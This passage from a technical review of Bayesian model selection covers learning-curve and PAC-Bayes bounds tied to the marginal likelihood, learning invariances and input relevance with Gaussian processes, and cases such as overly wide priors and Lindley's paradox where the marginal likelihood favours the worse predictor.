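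The same work quotes Sterkenburg (2025), who uses statistical learning theory to justify Occam's razor without assuming that the truth is simple. This defence concerns what a learner can guarantee about new data when choosing from a restricted class of hypotheses, not how probable those hypotheses are.

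## What does a high marginal likelihood imply about unseen data?

A high marginal likelihood implies an upper limit on a model's loss on new data, if the new data come from the same source as the training data. Van der Wilk and colleagues presented generalization from the training set to a test set only as a reasonable expectation, but two mathematical results support it. One holds on average over all the datasets that might have arisen, and the other holds with high probability for a single dataset. Neither proves that the model with the higher marginal likelihood will predict better.

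### A sum of test losses

Suppose the observations and their inputs are independent draws from one distribution. Let R(i) be the model's expected test loss after i observations, which is the average of −log p(y′ | y₁, …, yᵢ, M) over all possible training sets of size i and all possible new observations y′. Since each observation is as typical of new data as any test point, the expected loss at step i is R(i − 1), and adding up the steps gives

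E[−log p(y | M)] = R(0) + R(1) + … + R(n − 1)

This holds whether or not the model is true. It also means that one more observation raises the expected negative log marginal likelihood by exactly R(n). *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) credits this relation to the statistician Sumio Watanabe.

The modeller wants to know R(n), the first term after the end of the sum. If the learning curve never rises, R(n) is no larger than any term in the sum, so it is no larger than their average:

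R(n) ≤ (1/n) E[−log p(y | M)]

For example, if the expected log marginal likelihood of 1,000 observations is −800 nats, the expected loss on the next observation is at most 0.8 nats. In practice the modeller has one dataset, whose log marginal likelihood may be above or below the expected value by chance.

### When more data make predictions worse

The learning curve cannot rise if we average it over problems drawn from the model's own prior. A forecaster whose probabilities are correct cannot do better on average by ignoring an observation, and ignoring one of n observations is the same as having only n − 1. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Sellke and Yin, 2025) describes this as equivalent to the entropy of the posterior falling on average.

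For a particular problem, the curve can rise even if the model contains the truth. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) gives the example of a fair coin and a model with a uniform prior on the probability of heads. Before any flips, the model gives heads a probability of 1/2, which is correct. After one flip, the probability it gives heads is either 2/3 or 1/3, so its prediction is worse.

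| Flips observed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss on the next flip | 0.693 | 0.752 | 0.765 | 0.764 | 0.759 | 0.732 |

The loss returns to 0.693 only in the limit of infinitely many flips. The early rise makes the inequality for R(n) fail after one to six flips, but it holds from seven onwards. If each coin's bias were instead drawn from the uniform prior, the average loss would fall from 0.693 to 0.637 after one flip, as the theory requires.

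A false model can cause a more persistent rise in error. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) describes an experiment by Grünwald and van Ommen in which about half of the data came from a regression model that the learner could represent. The other half were noiseless points at a fixed location, which broke the learner's assumption of equal noise everywhere. As the sample grew, the squared error of Bayesian regression rose to a broad peak before it fell. Raising the likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power below one, so that the data count for less, reduced the peak, but Bayesian inference cannot learn the right power.

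It is unclear how common such rises are. Loog and Viering cite an initial study of 246 datasets and 20 classifiers in which temporary peaks, one kind of rise, did not seem to occur very often. They also report a case in which a Gaussian process with the wrong kernel had a learning curve with several peaks, but choosing the lengthscale and noise level by maximising the marginal likelihood made the curve fall steadily.

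Proofs for individual problems are scarce. Sellke and Yin give the first nontrivial proofs for maximum likelihood, which the language model GPT-5.2 Pro derived. They cover Gaussians with unknown covariance, among other cases, but concern a forecaster that plugs in the best-fitting parameters, so they do not apply directly to the marginal likelihood. When the variance of a one-dimensional Gaussian is unknown, that forecaster's expected loss is infinite after one or two observations, so summing its losses from the start would not give a useful bound.

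We can avoid the assumption about the curve by changing the predictor. Suppose we keep the n predictive distributions that the model had after 0, 1, …, n − 1 observations, and predict new data with their equal-weighted average. Because −log is convex, the loss of an average of probabilities never exceeds the average of their losses. The mixture's expected loss is therefore at most (1/n) E[−log p(y | M)], whatever the shape of the curve. The drawback is that the mixture includes predictions that used almost no data.

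### Why two bounds do not rank two models

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. One model learns the probability of heads from a uniform prior, and the other fixes it at one half. Over the first 40 flips, the average expected loss is 0.702 nats per flip for the learning model and 0.693 for the fixed model, so the fixed model has the higher expected log marginal likelihood. But on the next flip, the learning model has an expected loss of 0.685, compared with 0.693 for the fixed model. Each model's average is a correct upper bound on its expected loss on the next flip. The learning model's bound is higher, even though it predicts better, because its average includes the larger losses from its first few flips.

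The marginal likelihood ranks models by total loss, so its ranking also holds for the final loss if one model's learning curve is lower at every sample size. When the curves cross, the model with the lower total loss can have the higher final loss. Grünwald and Kotłowski (2011), in *Bounds on Individual Risk for Log-loss Predictors*, observed that the total loss of Bayesian prediction is often easy to bound but the loss at a fixed sample size is not, and they posed getting from the first bound to the second as an open problem. *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss* (2025) cites this problem in explaining why theorists find it hard even to define the task of predicting a single test outcome without assuming that the data are random.

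With enough data, the two rankings usually agree. If the models' learning curves level off at different losses, each model's average loss approaches its final loss, so the model that predicts better eventually has the higher marginal likelihood. In the coin example, this takes about 70 flips.

If both models contain the true distribution, their curves level off at the same height and differ only in how quickly they reach it. According to *Variational Approximation Error in Bayesian Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2018), the negative log marginal likelihood is then n times the average loss of the true distribution on the data, plus λ log n and smaller terms. For a regular model, λ is half the number of parameters, as in the BIC, but for neural networks it can be smaller. The expected test loss exceeds that of the true distribution by about λ/n, so with enough data the model with the smaller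 λ has both the higher marginal likelihood and the lower expected test loss. The theory doesn't give the amount of data needed, and the smaller terms can affect the comparison even when n is large, because log n grows slowly.

### A bound for a single dataset

The second result comes from the theory of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) bounds, which hold for all but a small fraction of the training sets that could have been drawn. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a distribution over the parameters w instead of a single setting. Let ℓ(w) be the average of −log p(yᵢ | w, M) over the training data, and let L(w) be the expected value of the same loss on a new observation. Let q be any distribution over w, which may depend on the training data.

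Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, connect these bounds to the marginal likelihood. The simplest case assumes that the training observations are independent draws from one distribution and that every loss lies between two numbers a and b. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every q at once:

E_q[L(w)] ≤ E_q[ℓ(w)] + (1/n) [KL(q, prior) + log(1/δ)] + ½(b − a)²

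The left side is the expected test loss of a parameter setting drawn at random from q. The right side consists of its expected training loss, a penalty for moving q away from the prior, a term that grows with the desired level of confidence, and a constant. The proof has three steps.

1. For any function φ(w), E_q[φ(w)] is at most KL(q, prior) + log E_prior[exp φ(w)]. We set φ(w) = n[L(w) − ℓ(w)], which measures how far the training loss understates the test loss.
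2. The quantity E_prior[exp φ(w)] varies from one dataset to another. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds its mean by a factor of more than 1/δ in at most a fraction δ of datasets. This produces the term log(1/δ).
3. Because the losses lie between a and b, an inequality due to Hoeffding limits that mean to exp[n(b − a)²/2]. Taking the logarithm and dividing by n gives the constant.

The second step averages over datasets while holding the prior fixed, so the prior must not depend on the data. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) also notes this requirement.

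### Why the Bayesian posterior minimises the bound

Only two terms on the right side depend on q. Multiplied by n, they are

E_q[−log p(y | w, M)] + KL(q, prior) = KL(q, posterior) − log p(y | M)

The equality follows from Bayes' rule, because p(y | w, M) times the prior equals the posterior times p(y | M). A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions are the same. The posterior is therefore the best choice of q, and it gives

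E_posterior[L(w)] ≤ −(1/n) log p(y | M) + (1/n) log(1/δ) + ½(b − a)²

A higher marginal likelihood gives a smaller upper bound on the test loss. Germain and colleagues turned the identity into explicit bounds of this kind, including for regression. They acknowledge that Grünwald had already stated the identity, following an observation by Zhang.

The symmetric model in the two-point example illustrates the trade-off. Its Gaussian loss has no upper limit, so this simple version of the bound does not apply, but the two terms that depend on q are the same.

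| Choice of q for the free function value | Expected training loss × n | KL(q, prior) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prior (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | 18.585 | 0 | 18.585 |
| Narrow, around the best fit (mean 0.95, standard deviation 0.1) | −0.340 | 2.259 | 1.919 |
| The posterior (mean 0.905, standard deviation 0.218) | 0.057 | 1.455 | 1.512 |

The smallest sum is the negative log marginal likelihood from the earlier tables. The narrow distribution fits the data better than the posterior does but is further from the prior.

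### How tight the bound is

The constant ½(b − a)² does not shrink as the data grow, and it can make the bound useless. Germain and colleagues tested this bound on simulated linear regression with 20 inputs, clipping the loss to lie between 1 and 4. The bound was 6.4 with 10 observations and 5.8 with a million, although no loss could exceed 4.

An alternative due to Catoni makes the same assumptions but is less wasteful:

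E_posterior[L(w)] ≤ a + (b − a) / (1 − e^(a − b)) × [1 − e^a (δ p(y | M))^(1/n)]

This bound also falls as the marginal likelihood rises. But if a = 1, b = 4 and the negative log marginal likelihood settles at 2 nats per observation, the bound settles at about 3.0, so it stays about 1 nat higher however much data there are. Germain and colleagues derived a third version for losses with no upper limit, which holds if very large losses are rare enough. In their experiment, its constant was about 0.14 nats, and it was the tightest of the three versions they plotted, for up to a million observations.

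We can remove the gap by dividing the penalty by √n instead of n, but that bound became useful only with about 100,000 observations. The Bayesian posterior also no longer minimises the bound, because the q that does gives the data less weight. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) makes a similar point about another standard PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to the Bayesian posterior but usually has a different minimiser. The marginal likelihood therefore corresponds to one of a family of bounds, and often not the tightest.

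*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) studies bounds whose right side is the negative logarithm of an integral over the prior. This integral has the same form as a marginal likelihood, so the mathematics that gives the λ log n term above can also describe how such a bound behaves when the data do not determine a model's parameters uniquely.

For classifiers that fit their training data perfectly, the marginal likelihood is the total prior probability of the functions that fit. *Position* (2025), a paper on measures of generalisation in deep learning, compares a bound built on this probability with measures computed from trained networks, many of which it finds fragile. The bound rises when experimenters corrupt the labels, and it ranks three image datasets correctly by difficulty. It also tracks how fast test error falls with more data, which depends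 mainly on the dataset. These results are encouraging, but they show that the bound can separate easy datasets from hard ones, which is a different task from choosing between two architectures on the same dataset.

### One function or an average of many

The left side of the bound, E_posterior[L(w)], is the average loss of single functions drawn from the posterior. A Bayesian predicts with the posterior predictive, which averages the functions' probabilities before taking the logarithm. Because −log is convex, the posterior predictive's loss is never higher than the average loss of single functions. The bound therefore also holds for the posterior predictive, but it may greatly overstate its loss.

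The unconstrained model in the two-point example shows the difference. Suppose a new observation at x = +1, made after training, is again 0.9. Functions drawn from the posterior have an average loss of 0.256 nats on it, while the posterior predictive has a loss of 0.108 nats.

The difference can matter more for neural networks, whose posteriors have many separate peaks. Lotfi and colleagues point out that combining networks from different peaks can improve predictions considerably, because the networks make different mistakes. Combining them hardly changes the bound, because a single draw from one peak is about as good as a single draw from another. The expectation identity does not have this weakness, because every R(i) is the loss of the posterior predictive.

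### The cost of choosing among models

The bound applies to a model that the modeller fixed before seeing the data. To compare k models, we need all k bounds to hold. If each one fails with probability at most δ/k, the probability that any of them fails is at most δ. Using δ/k in place of δ changes log(1/δ) to log(k/δ), which adds (log k)/n to each bound. For 1,000 models and 10,000 observations, this adds only 0.0007 nats.

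Germain and colleagues conclude that choosing the model with the highest marginal likelihood is the same as choosing the one with the lowest bound. This requires the constant to be the same for every model. In their formula for linear regression, however, the constant grows with the prior variance and the number of inputs, so the two choices could differ if each model has its own constant. They also show that averaging over the models gives a tighter bound than selecting one.

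In an illustration with polynomials of degree 1 to 7 and 15 noisy observations of a sine wave, degree 3 had the highest marginal likelihood. The training loss fell sharply from degree 2 to degree 3 and only slightly afterwards, while the KL penalty kept rising. On 1,000 test observations, the loss tended to increase beyond degree 4. Degree 3 was a sensible choice here, but one example cannot show how often the highest marginal likelihood identifies a sensible model.

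The simple bound gives no guarantee for a gradient-based search over continuous hyperparameters, because the set of models is infinite. Lotfi and colleagues argue that nothing can be guaranteed in this case, but counting the settings a computer can store recovers some of the guarantee. A hyperparameter stored in 32 bits has at most 2³² values, so it adds 22.2 nats to the penalty. With 50,000 observations, ten such hyperparameters add 0.004 nats per observation, which is negligible if the constant holds for every setting. A million would add about 440 nats per observation, making the guarantee worthless.

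*Graph-Guided Bayesian Factor Analysis* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to a complete selection procedure, which ranks models by their evidence lower bound, a computable quantity that never exceeds the log marginal likelihood. It proves a bound that holds for all candidates and all approximate posteriors at once, which requires adding the logarithm of the number of models. The risk of the selected model is then at most the bound for any candidate that the search visits, plus that logarithm.

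### The dispute over what the bound justifies

Lotfi and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it justifies selecting models by marginal likelihood. An upper bound can be far above the true loss, so a model with a poor bound may still predict well. This happens when the prior is broad but little data is needed to find a good solution, because the KL penalty is then large even though the posterior is excellent.

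They add that the bounds are a poor guide to building neural networks. Researchers obtain the tightest bounds by compressing networks severely, which makes the predictions worse. Adding parameters usually improves predictions but loosens the bounds, and across architectures, tighter bounds can even accompany worse predictions. However, many of these bounds use a distribution q that is nothing like the Bayesian posterior, so this evidence bears only indirectly on the marginal likelihood.

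Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) reply in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* that a high marginal likelihood does provide a guarantee on new data, by the theorem of Germain and colleagues. They write that good performance is guaranteed if the modeller selects by marginal likelihood and computes the posterior correctly. They concede that Bayesian inference minimises "some" PAC-Bayes bound, not necessarily the tightest, and call the debate "far from concluded".

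The two sides are mostly defending different claims. The reply is right that a sufficiently high marginal likelihood limits an individual model's loss. But this doesn't guarantee that the model with the highest marginal likelihood will perform well, because if all the candidates are poor, even the best one's bound may be too loose to rule out any loss. The objection is right that the theorem doesn't rank models, but it doesn't show that ranking them by marginal likelihood is usually wrong, which has to be tested by experiment.

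To prove from such bounds that model A predicts better than model B, we would need A's upper bound to be below a lower bound on B's loss, but the theorem gives no lower bounds. Even if we knew B's loss exactly, we couldn't prove a difference smaller than the constant, which is 0.14 nats in the regression experiment. For neural networks, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) reports that the best PAC-Bayes bounds are still much weaker than estimates from held-out test data. A modeller who needs a tight guarantee for one trained network will therefore usually do better to hold out some data.

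## Can it learn which invariances and inputs matter?

Modellers can learn useful invariances and identify relevant inputs by maximising the marginal likelihood. The clearest evidence comes from Gaussian processes, because good approximations to their marginal likelihood exist. When the method fails for Gaussian processes, it is often because the optimiser stopped before reaching the best setting, not because a worse setting had a higher marginal likelihood.

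### Building an invariance into a kernel

If a transformation leaves a function's value unchanged, applying it twice does too. An invariant function must therefore also be invariant to every combination of its transformations. The orbit of an input x is the set of all inputs that these combinations can produce from x. Under rotations by 90°, for example, the orbit of an image usually contains four images. We can turn any function g into an invariant function f by summing it over the orbit:

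f(x) = Σ g(a), over all a in the orbit of x

Two inputs in the same orbit have the same sum, so f gives them the same value. If g has a Gaussian process prior with kernel k_g, then f is also a Gaussian process, because sums of jointly Gaussian variables are Gaussian. Its kernel is a double sum:

k_f(x, x′) = Σ Σ k_g(a, b), over all a in the orbit of x and all b in the orbit of x′

The symmetric model in the two-point example has this form. The orbit of +1 under reflection is {−1, +1}. If g(−1) and g(+1) are independent with variance ½, then f(−1) and f(+1) both equal g(−1) + g(+1), so each has variance 1 and their covariance is also 1.

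Another approach moves every input to a standard representative of its orbit. *Symmetry-Aware Bayesian Optimization via Max Kernels* (2025) gives the example of a square centred on the origin, where 90° rotations can bring any point into one quadrant. Finding such a region can be hard for other symmetries.

### From strict invariance to an adjustable range

Strict invariance is often too strong. A function that is strictly invariant to 10° rotations is also invariant to eighteen of them in a row, which turn a 6 into a 9. van der Wilk and colleagues therefore aim for what they call insensitivity, where a random transformation is unlikely to change the function's value by much. They replace the orbit with a probability density p(a | x) over transformed copies of x, and the double sum becomes a double integral:

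k_f(x, x′) = ∫∫ p(a | x) p(b | x′) k_g(a, b) da db

Suppose the density is uniform over rotations of up to α in either direction, and g changes so quickly with angle that its values at different angles are almost independent. Then the correlation between f's values at two angles is the fraction of their rotation ranges that overlaps.

| Range α | Correlation at 20° apart | Correlation at 180° apart |
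|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.78 | 0 |
| 135° | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| 180° | 1 | 1 |

When the range α is 45°, a slightly tilted 6 affects the prediction for an upright 6, but an upside-down 6 does not. When α is 180°, the invariance is strict. α is a continuous hyperparameter, so the marginal likelihood has a gradient with respect to it.

*Sample-efficient Bayesian Optimisation Using Known Invariances* (2024) softens an invariance differently, by mixing an invariant kernel, weighted 1 − ε, with an ordinary kernel, weighted ε. In the two-point example, this mixture of the symmetric and unconstrained models gives f(−1) and f(+1) a covariance of 1 − ε. In the paper's experiments, the fully invariant kernel still did much better than the ordinary one when the true function departed slightly from symmetry.

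Engineers more often encourage invariance by data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training examples to the dataset. This makes the marginal likelihood unusable for comparing models, because the copies are not new observations. Matymov, Tran and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* that treating K copies as independent is like raising the likelihood of the original example to the power K. In the unconstrained model of the two-point example, the function value at a point has a standard deviation of 0.30 after one observation there. Entering that observation ten times reduces this to 0.10, although the copies add no information. An invariant kernel avoids this problem because it uses each observation only once.

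### Learning the range by gradient

The double integral has no exact solution for realistic image transformations, and exact Gaussian process calculations take time proportional to the cube of the number of observations. van der Wilk and colleagues therefore maximise an evidence lower bound:

log p(y | θ) ≥ Σᵢ E_q[log p(yᵢ | f(xᵢ))] − KL(q, prior)

Here θ contains the kernel's hyperparameters, including those of the transformations, and q approximates the posterior. Describing q by the values of a Gaussian process at a limited number of "inducing" inputs removes the cubic cost. These are values of g instead of f, so the KL term involves only the simple kernel k_g, and random samples of transformed images are enough to estimate everything else.

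The bound contains squares of averages, and squaring a sample mean gives a biased estimate of them. If a and b are two independent samples, then on average the square of their mean exceeds the square of the true average by half the variance, while the product ab equals it. Van der Wilk and colleagues therefore use only products of different samples, which gives an unbiased estimate of the bound when the noise is Gaussian.

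To learn a symmetric range of rotations, we can draw u uniformly between −1 and 1 and rotate the image by αu. We can then differentiate the bound with respect to α through the rotated image, so an optimiser can adjust α together with the lengthscale and the noise variance.

The bound is lower than the log marginal likelihood by KL(q, posterior). If q fits the posterior better for some values of α than for others, maximising the bound will favour those values. Van der Wilk and colleagues acknowledge such biases, but say this one is well understood and that more inducing points reduce it.

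### The handwritten-digit experiments

They tested the method on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. In the first test, the model had to tell odd digits from even ones in randomly rotated images. When the rotations went up to 90° in either direction, the model recovered the range well. When they went up to 180°, it underestimated the range, but its test error was still much lower than that of a Gaussian process without the invariance. The model may have underestimated the range because widening it further would have helped little. In the simplified calculation above, a range of 135° already gives any two angles a correlation of at least 0.67.

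The second test used all ten digits in their usual orientation.

| Transformations in the kernel | Test error (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.15 ± 0.03 |
| Rotations, learned range | 2.08 ± 0.06 |
| All affine transformations, learned ranges | 1.35 ± 0.07 |
| Local deformations, learned size | 1.47 ± 0.05 |

Affine transformations include rotation, scaling, shear and shifts. Learning their ranges removed more than a third of the errors, while learning rotation alone made almost no difference. Both richer kernels reached similar results from a wide range of starting values. Van der Wilk and colleagues used no validation set and monitored training using only the bound on the training data.

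This was the first demonstration that a model could learn such invariances by following the gradient of an approximate marginal likelihood, but it was limited. The designers still chose the families of transformations, and other methods already classified MNIST more accurately. For the ten-digit task, the designers had to treat the class labels as numbers with Gaussian noise, so the bound approximated the marginal likelihood of a model that was clearly wrong about the labels, though it still led to a better classifier.

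### Was the criterion or the optimiser at fault?

In the third test, on digits rotated by any angle, the learned invariances did worse than a fixed rotational invariance, even though a learned rotation range could have reached the fixed setting. The fixed model also had the highest bound, so the criterion ranked the models correctly, but the optimiser failed to find the best one. Van der Wilk and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of optimising the transformations, the kernel and q at the same time.

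This comparison gives a general way to diagnose failures. If a setting with a higher marginal likelihood also predicts better, but the optimiser did not reach it, the problem is the optimiser. Restarting from other values or fixing some hyperparameters may then help. If the setting with the higher marginal likelihood predicts worse, a better optimiser will make the predictions worse. When only a bound is available, a loose approximation could cause either pattern, so it helps to check whether the result changes with more inducing points.

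### Relevant inputs

Choosing relevant inputs is a special case of learning an invariance, because a function that ignores an input is invariant to every shift of that input. Automatic relevance determination (ARD) gives each input xⱼ its own lengthscale ℓⱼ:

k(x, x′) = σ_f² exp(−½ Σⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)² / ℓⱼ²)

where σ_f² is the prior variance of the function. As ℓⱼ grows, the term for xⱼ disappears and the function becomes flat in that direction. We can get the same effect from the double-integral kernel. If g has lengthscale ℓ in one input and we average it over Gaussian shifts of that input with standard deviation s, the result has lengthscale √(ℓ² + 2s²), apart from a change of overall scale. Shifts with a standard deviation of 10 turn a lengthscale of 1 into 14.2.

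Suppose two observations differ by 2 units in one input and agree in all the others, with σ_f² = 1 and noise variance 0.1. The table gives the log marginal likelihood for two possible outcomes.

| Lengthscale of the differing input | Observations 1.0 and 0.9 | Observations 1.0 and −0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.659 | −2.863 |
| 3 | −2.039 | −4.573 |
| 10 | −1.598 | −8.678 |
| 100 | −1.513 | −10.067 |
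| Infinite | −1.512 | −10.084 |

With an infinite lengthscale, the model treats these two observations exactly as the symmetric model did in the two-point example, so it scores well when they agree and badly when they disagree. Increasing the lengthscale from 100 to infinity gains only 0.001 nats, so an optimiser will usually stop at a large finite value.

Cai surveys how well automatic relevance determination (ARD) works. In one demonstration with 120 observations and two inputs, the learned lengthscales were about 1.7 for the input that mattered and 140 for the one that didn't. In another, with 150 observations, Cai mixed three relevant inputs with a growing number of irrelevant ones. With 40 inputs in total, the two strongest relevant inputs still stood out clearly, but the weakest was almost indistinguishable from the irrelevant ones. Cai recommends ARD for up to roughly twenty inputs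 and a few thousand observations.

### When relevance determination fails

Some failures come from the search, because the data-fit term and the log-determinant can combine to give the marginal likelihood several local maxima, each with a different set of apparently relevant inputs. Cai advises starting the search from several points and keeping the result with the highest marginal likelihood.

With many inputs, the optimiser may not move. If 100 inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and every lengthscale is 0.693, a common starting value, two typical points have a prior correlation of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The observations are then almost unrelated under the model, and a small change in any one lengthscale barely affects the marginal likelihood. With lengthscales of 10, the correlation is about 0.92. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) found that gradients vanished when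 lengthscales started too short, and that a prior favouring long lengthscales counteracted this. *Standard Gaussian Process is All You Need for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2024) changed only the starting values, which stopped the gradients from vanishing and improved performance dramatically, so the marginal likelihood itself was not the problem.

Other failures come from misreading the lengthscales. A lengthscale measures how quickly the function varies with an input, not how much the input contributes to predictions. A large straight trend can contribute more than a small ripple, yet have a longer lengthscale. Cai cites work showing that ARD therefore overstates the relevance of nonlinear effects compared with linear ones of equal predictive importance. The data also determine lengthscales poorly. For one common kernel on a bounded region, even unlimited data determine only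 the ratio of the prior variance to the lengthscale, so two fits can make nearly the same predictions with different lengthscales.

ARD also ranks inputs rather than selecting them, so the analyst has to choose a cut-off. One method is to add an artificial input that is known to be irrelevant and keep only the inputs that clearly score above it. The candidates may also not include the right invariance. If the response depends only on x₁ + x₂, it stays the same when x₁ rises and x₂ falls by the same amount. Separate lengthscales cannot represent this invariance, and ARD will rate both inputs as relevant.

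The criterion itself can also fail. Cai reports that Qi and colleagues showed in 2004 that maximising the marginal likelihood over many lengthscales can push them to extreme values that worsen predictions. They proposed choosing lengthscales by leave-one-out performance instead. No theorem guarantees that ordinary ARD finds the right inputs as the data grow. Jiang and Tokdar proved such a guarantee in 2021, but for a prior that switches each input on or off.

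### Symmetry discovery since 2018

Some newer methods still use the marginal likelihood. *Noether's razor* (2024) learns conserved quantities, which correspond to symmetries of a physical system, by maximising a variational lower bound. It justifies this with the product-rule argument from the 2018 paper. Matymov and colleagues apply a similar bound to data augmentation in neural networks. They show that one part of their approximation error can grow with the spread of the transformations, so maximising the bound may select ranges that are too narrow.

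Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 uses other criteria, often with the more ambitious aim of discovering the transformations themselves instead of learning the range of a known one. Many of these methods look for generators, matrices that describe infinitesimal transformations. For example, the matrix L = [0, −1; 1, 0] generates rotations of the plane, because the matrix exponential of wL is a rotation by w radians.

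Santos-Escriche, Lin and Jegelka (2025), in *LieAugmenter*, learn generators together with a neural network. Their main loss combines prediction error with a penalty for predictions that do not transform correctly. They prove that, under suitable conditions, minimising this loss selects only true symmetries. But any subgroup of the true symmetries also minimises it, including the one that contains only the identity. To choose among these subgroups, they add three penalties, one of which discourages transformed inputs that resemble the originals. Benton and colleagues addressed the same problem by rewarding wider ranges. Santos-Escriche and colleagues report that their results are robust to the weights of the penalties.

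*A Bayesian Framework for Symmetry Inference in Chaotic Attractors* (Ghanem, Chang and Mrad, 2025) describes its method as Bayesian model selection with an Occam's razor, but the method does not compute a marginal likelihood. It measures how far a cloud of points lies from its transformed copies, takes the average squared distance C over a symmetry group, and gives the group a probability proportional to exp(−λC), where the user sets λ. With 150 very noisy points from a system with the symmetry of an equilateral triangle, the method gave the correct group a probability of 72.8%.

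Their razor favours smaller groups, whereas the marginal likelihood favours a larger group if its extra symmetries help prediction. A group that contains only the identity always has C = 0, so this score could never rank a symmetry above no symmetry. The triangle experiment avoided this problem because every candidate had some symmetry.

Two methods write the symmetry explicitly. *Spectral Discovery of Continuous Symmetries via Generalized Fourier Transforms* (2026) uses Fourier analysis to find the symmetry while training the predictor. *LieDiscover* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to build formulas for generators. On noisy data from differential equations, it recovered more of the known symmetries than its competitors in 23 of 24 comparisons. For input structure, *A Weighted Kernel Method for Approximation that Adapts to Learned Multivariable Structure* (2026) keeps a data-fit term like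 ARD's but omits the log-determinant. It chooses how much weight to give different groups of inputs by minimising the size of the fitted function, as measured by the kernel.

The strongest guarantee comes from a method that uses held-out data. In *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances*, Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2026) draw random transformations from a known finite group of candidates. They fit a regression with and without invariance to each one, and keep the transformation if imposing the invariance does not raise the test error by more than a set threshold. They prove that this recovers the true symmetry group with high probability, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The proof requires that the true symmetries make up a large enough share of the candidates and that the target function is not nearly symmetric in other ways. It covers only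 exact symmetries from a finite group, so it does not apply to a continuous range of rotations like the one van der Wilk and colleagues learned.

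## When does it prefer the model that predicts worse?

The marginal likelihood can rank a worse predictor above a better one when the better model starts with a poor prior but learns quickly, because its early losses still count toward the total. It can also overrate a model when a modeller tunes the prior so closely to the training data that the early losses almost disappear.

### A prior that is too wide

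Suppose we give the symmetric model in the two-point example a prior variance of 10,000 instead of 1, and leave the unconstrained model unchanged.

| Model | Score for y₁ = 1.0 | Score for y₂ = 0.9 | Log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, prior variance 1 | −1.421 | −0.091 | −1.512 |
| Symmetric, prior variance 10,000 | −5.524 | −0.139 | −5.663 |
| Unconstrained, prior variance 1 | −1.421 | −1.335 | −2.756 |

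After seeing y₁, the symmetric model with the wide prior predicts 1.00 ± 0.45 for y₂, which is almost as good as the original symmetric model's prediction and far better than the unconstrained model's. Yet its marginal likelihood is about 18 times lower than the unconstrained model's, because it spread its prediction for y₁ over hundreds of units. The unconstrained model ranks higher once the symmetric model's prior variance exceeds about 29, even though the size of a function's values has nothing to do with whether the function is symmetric.

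More data corrects the ranking slowly. If the true value is 0.95 at both inputs and we keep observing both equally often, the symmetric model with the wide prior overtakes the unconstrained one only after about 1,800 observations on average.

Whether the low score is a mistake depends on where the next observations fall. The symmetric model is the better choice if they fall at −1 or +1, where the wide prior no longer matters. But if they fall at new pairs of inputs with independent function values, the model will again lose about 5.5 nats on the first observation of each pair, and its low marginal likelihood correctly indicates these losses.

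The same effect appears in hypothesis tests, where statisticians call it Lindley's paradox. Suppose 100 draws from a Gaussian with variance 1 have an average of 0.3, which is three standard errors from zero. A significance test rejects a mean of zero, with a p-value of 0.003. For a Bayesian comparison, suppose one model fixes the mean at zero and another learns it from the data, using a Gaussian prior centred on zero.

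| Prior variance of the mean | Posterior mean | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.297 | 8.6 in favour of learning the mean |
| 10,000 | 0.300 | 11 in favour of zero |
| 1,000,000 | 0.300 | 111 in favour of zero |

The three priors lead to almost identical predictions but opposite conclusions about the models. Fong and Holmes point out that the term S(n) in the cross-validation sum scores only the prior, and that we can make this term as negative as we like by widening the prior.

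Lotfi and colleagues show that the effect can favour a plainly worse predictor. They also learned the mean of a Gaussian, and found that widening the prior beyond a certain point kept lowering the marginal likelihood without changing the test predictions. They then built a second model whose prior had a variance of only 0.07 around a badly chosen mean of 2. This model fitted the data poorly but had a higher marginal likelihood than a model with a wide prior and nearly ideal predictions.

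The marginal likelihood is defensible here, because a prior variance of 10,000 expresses a belief that the mean is probably tens of units from zero, and an average of 0.3 is evidence against that belief. But few people who choose such a prior hold that belief. They usually choose it to keep the prior from influencing the posterior. It does that well, but it causes problems when they also use it to compare models.

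### A better model that starts badly

A wide prior does more damage in a flexible model, because each parameter that the data must determine adds to the cost. Lotfi and colleagues demonstrate this with sums of waves:

f(x) = Σ [a_d sin(dx) + b_d cos(dx)], for d = 1, …, D

The data came from a model of order D = 9 whose coefficients at order d had a standard deviation of 1/d², so the faster waves were much weaker. The 100 inputs were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the added noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. The experiment compared a model of order 3 with one of order 9, both with a standard Gaussian prior on every coefficient. Only the order-9 model can represent the true function.

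The log marginal likelihood was 53.8 for order 3 and 28.9 for order 9, a Bayes factor of about 65 billion in favour of order 3, even though order 3 cannot be right. Once there were 50 or 60 observations, order 9 predicted the next one better, but the marginal likelihood favoured order 3 until there were 297. It therefore chose the worse predictor for datasets between those sizes and the better one for smaller or larger datasets.

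The bad start comes from the prior. Since sin² + cos² = 1, a standard Gaussian prior on every coefficient gives the function a prior variance equal to the order, which is 9 for the larger model and 3 for the smaller one. The process that generated the data had a variance of only 1.08. The order-9 model's prior also gave the ninth wave the same standard deviation as the first, although the ninth wave's true standard deviation was about 0.01.

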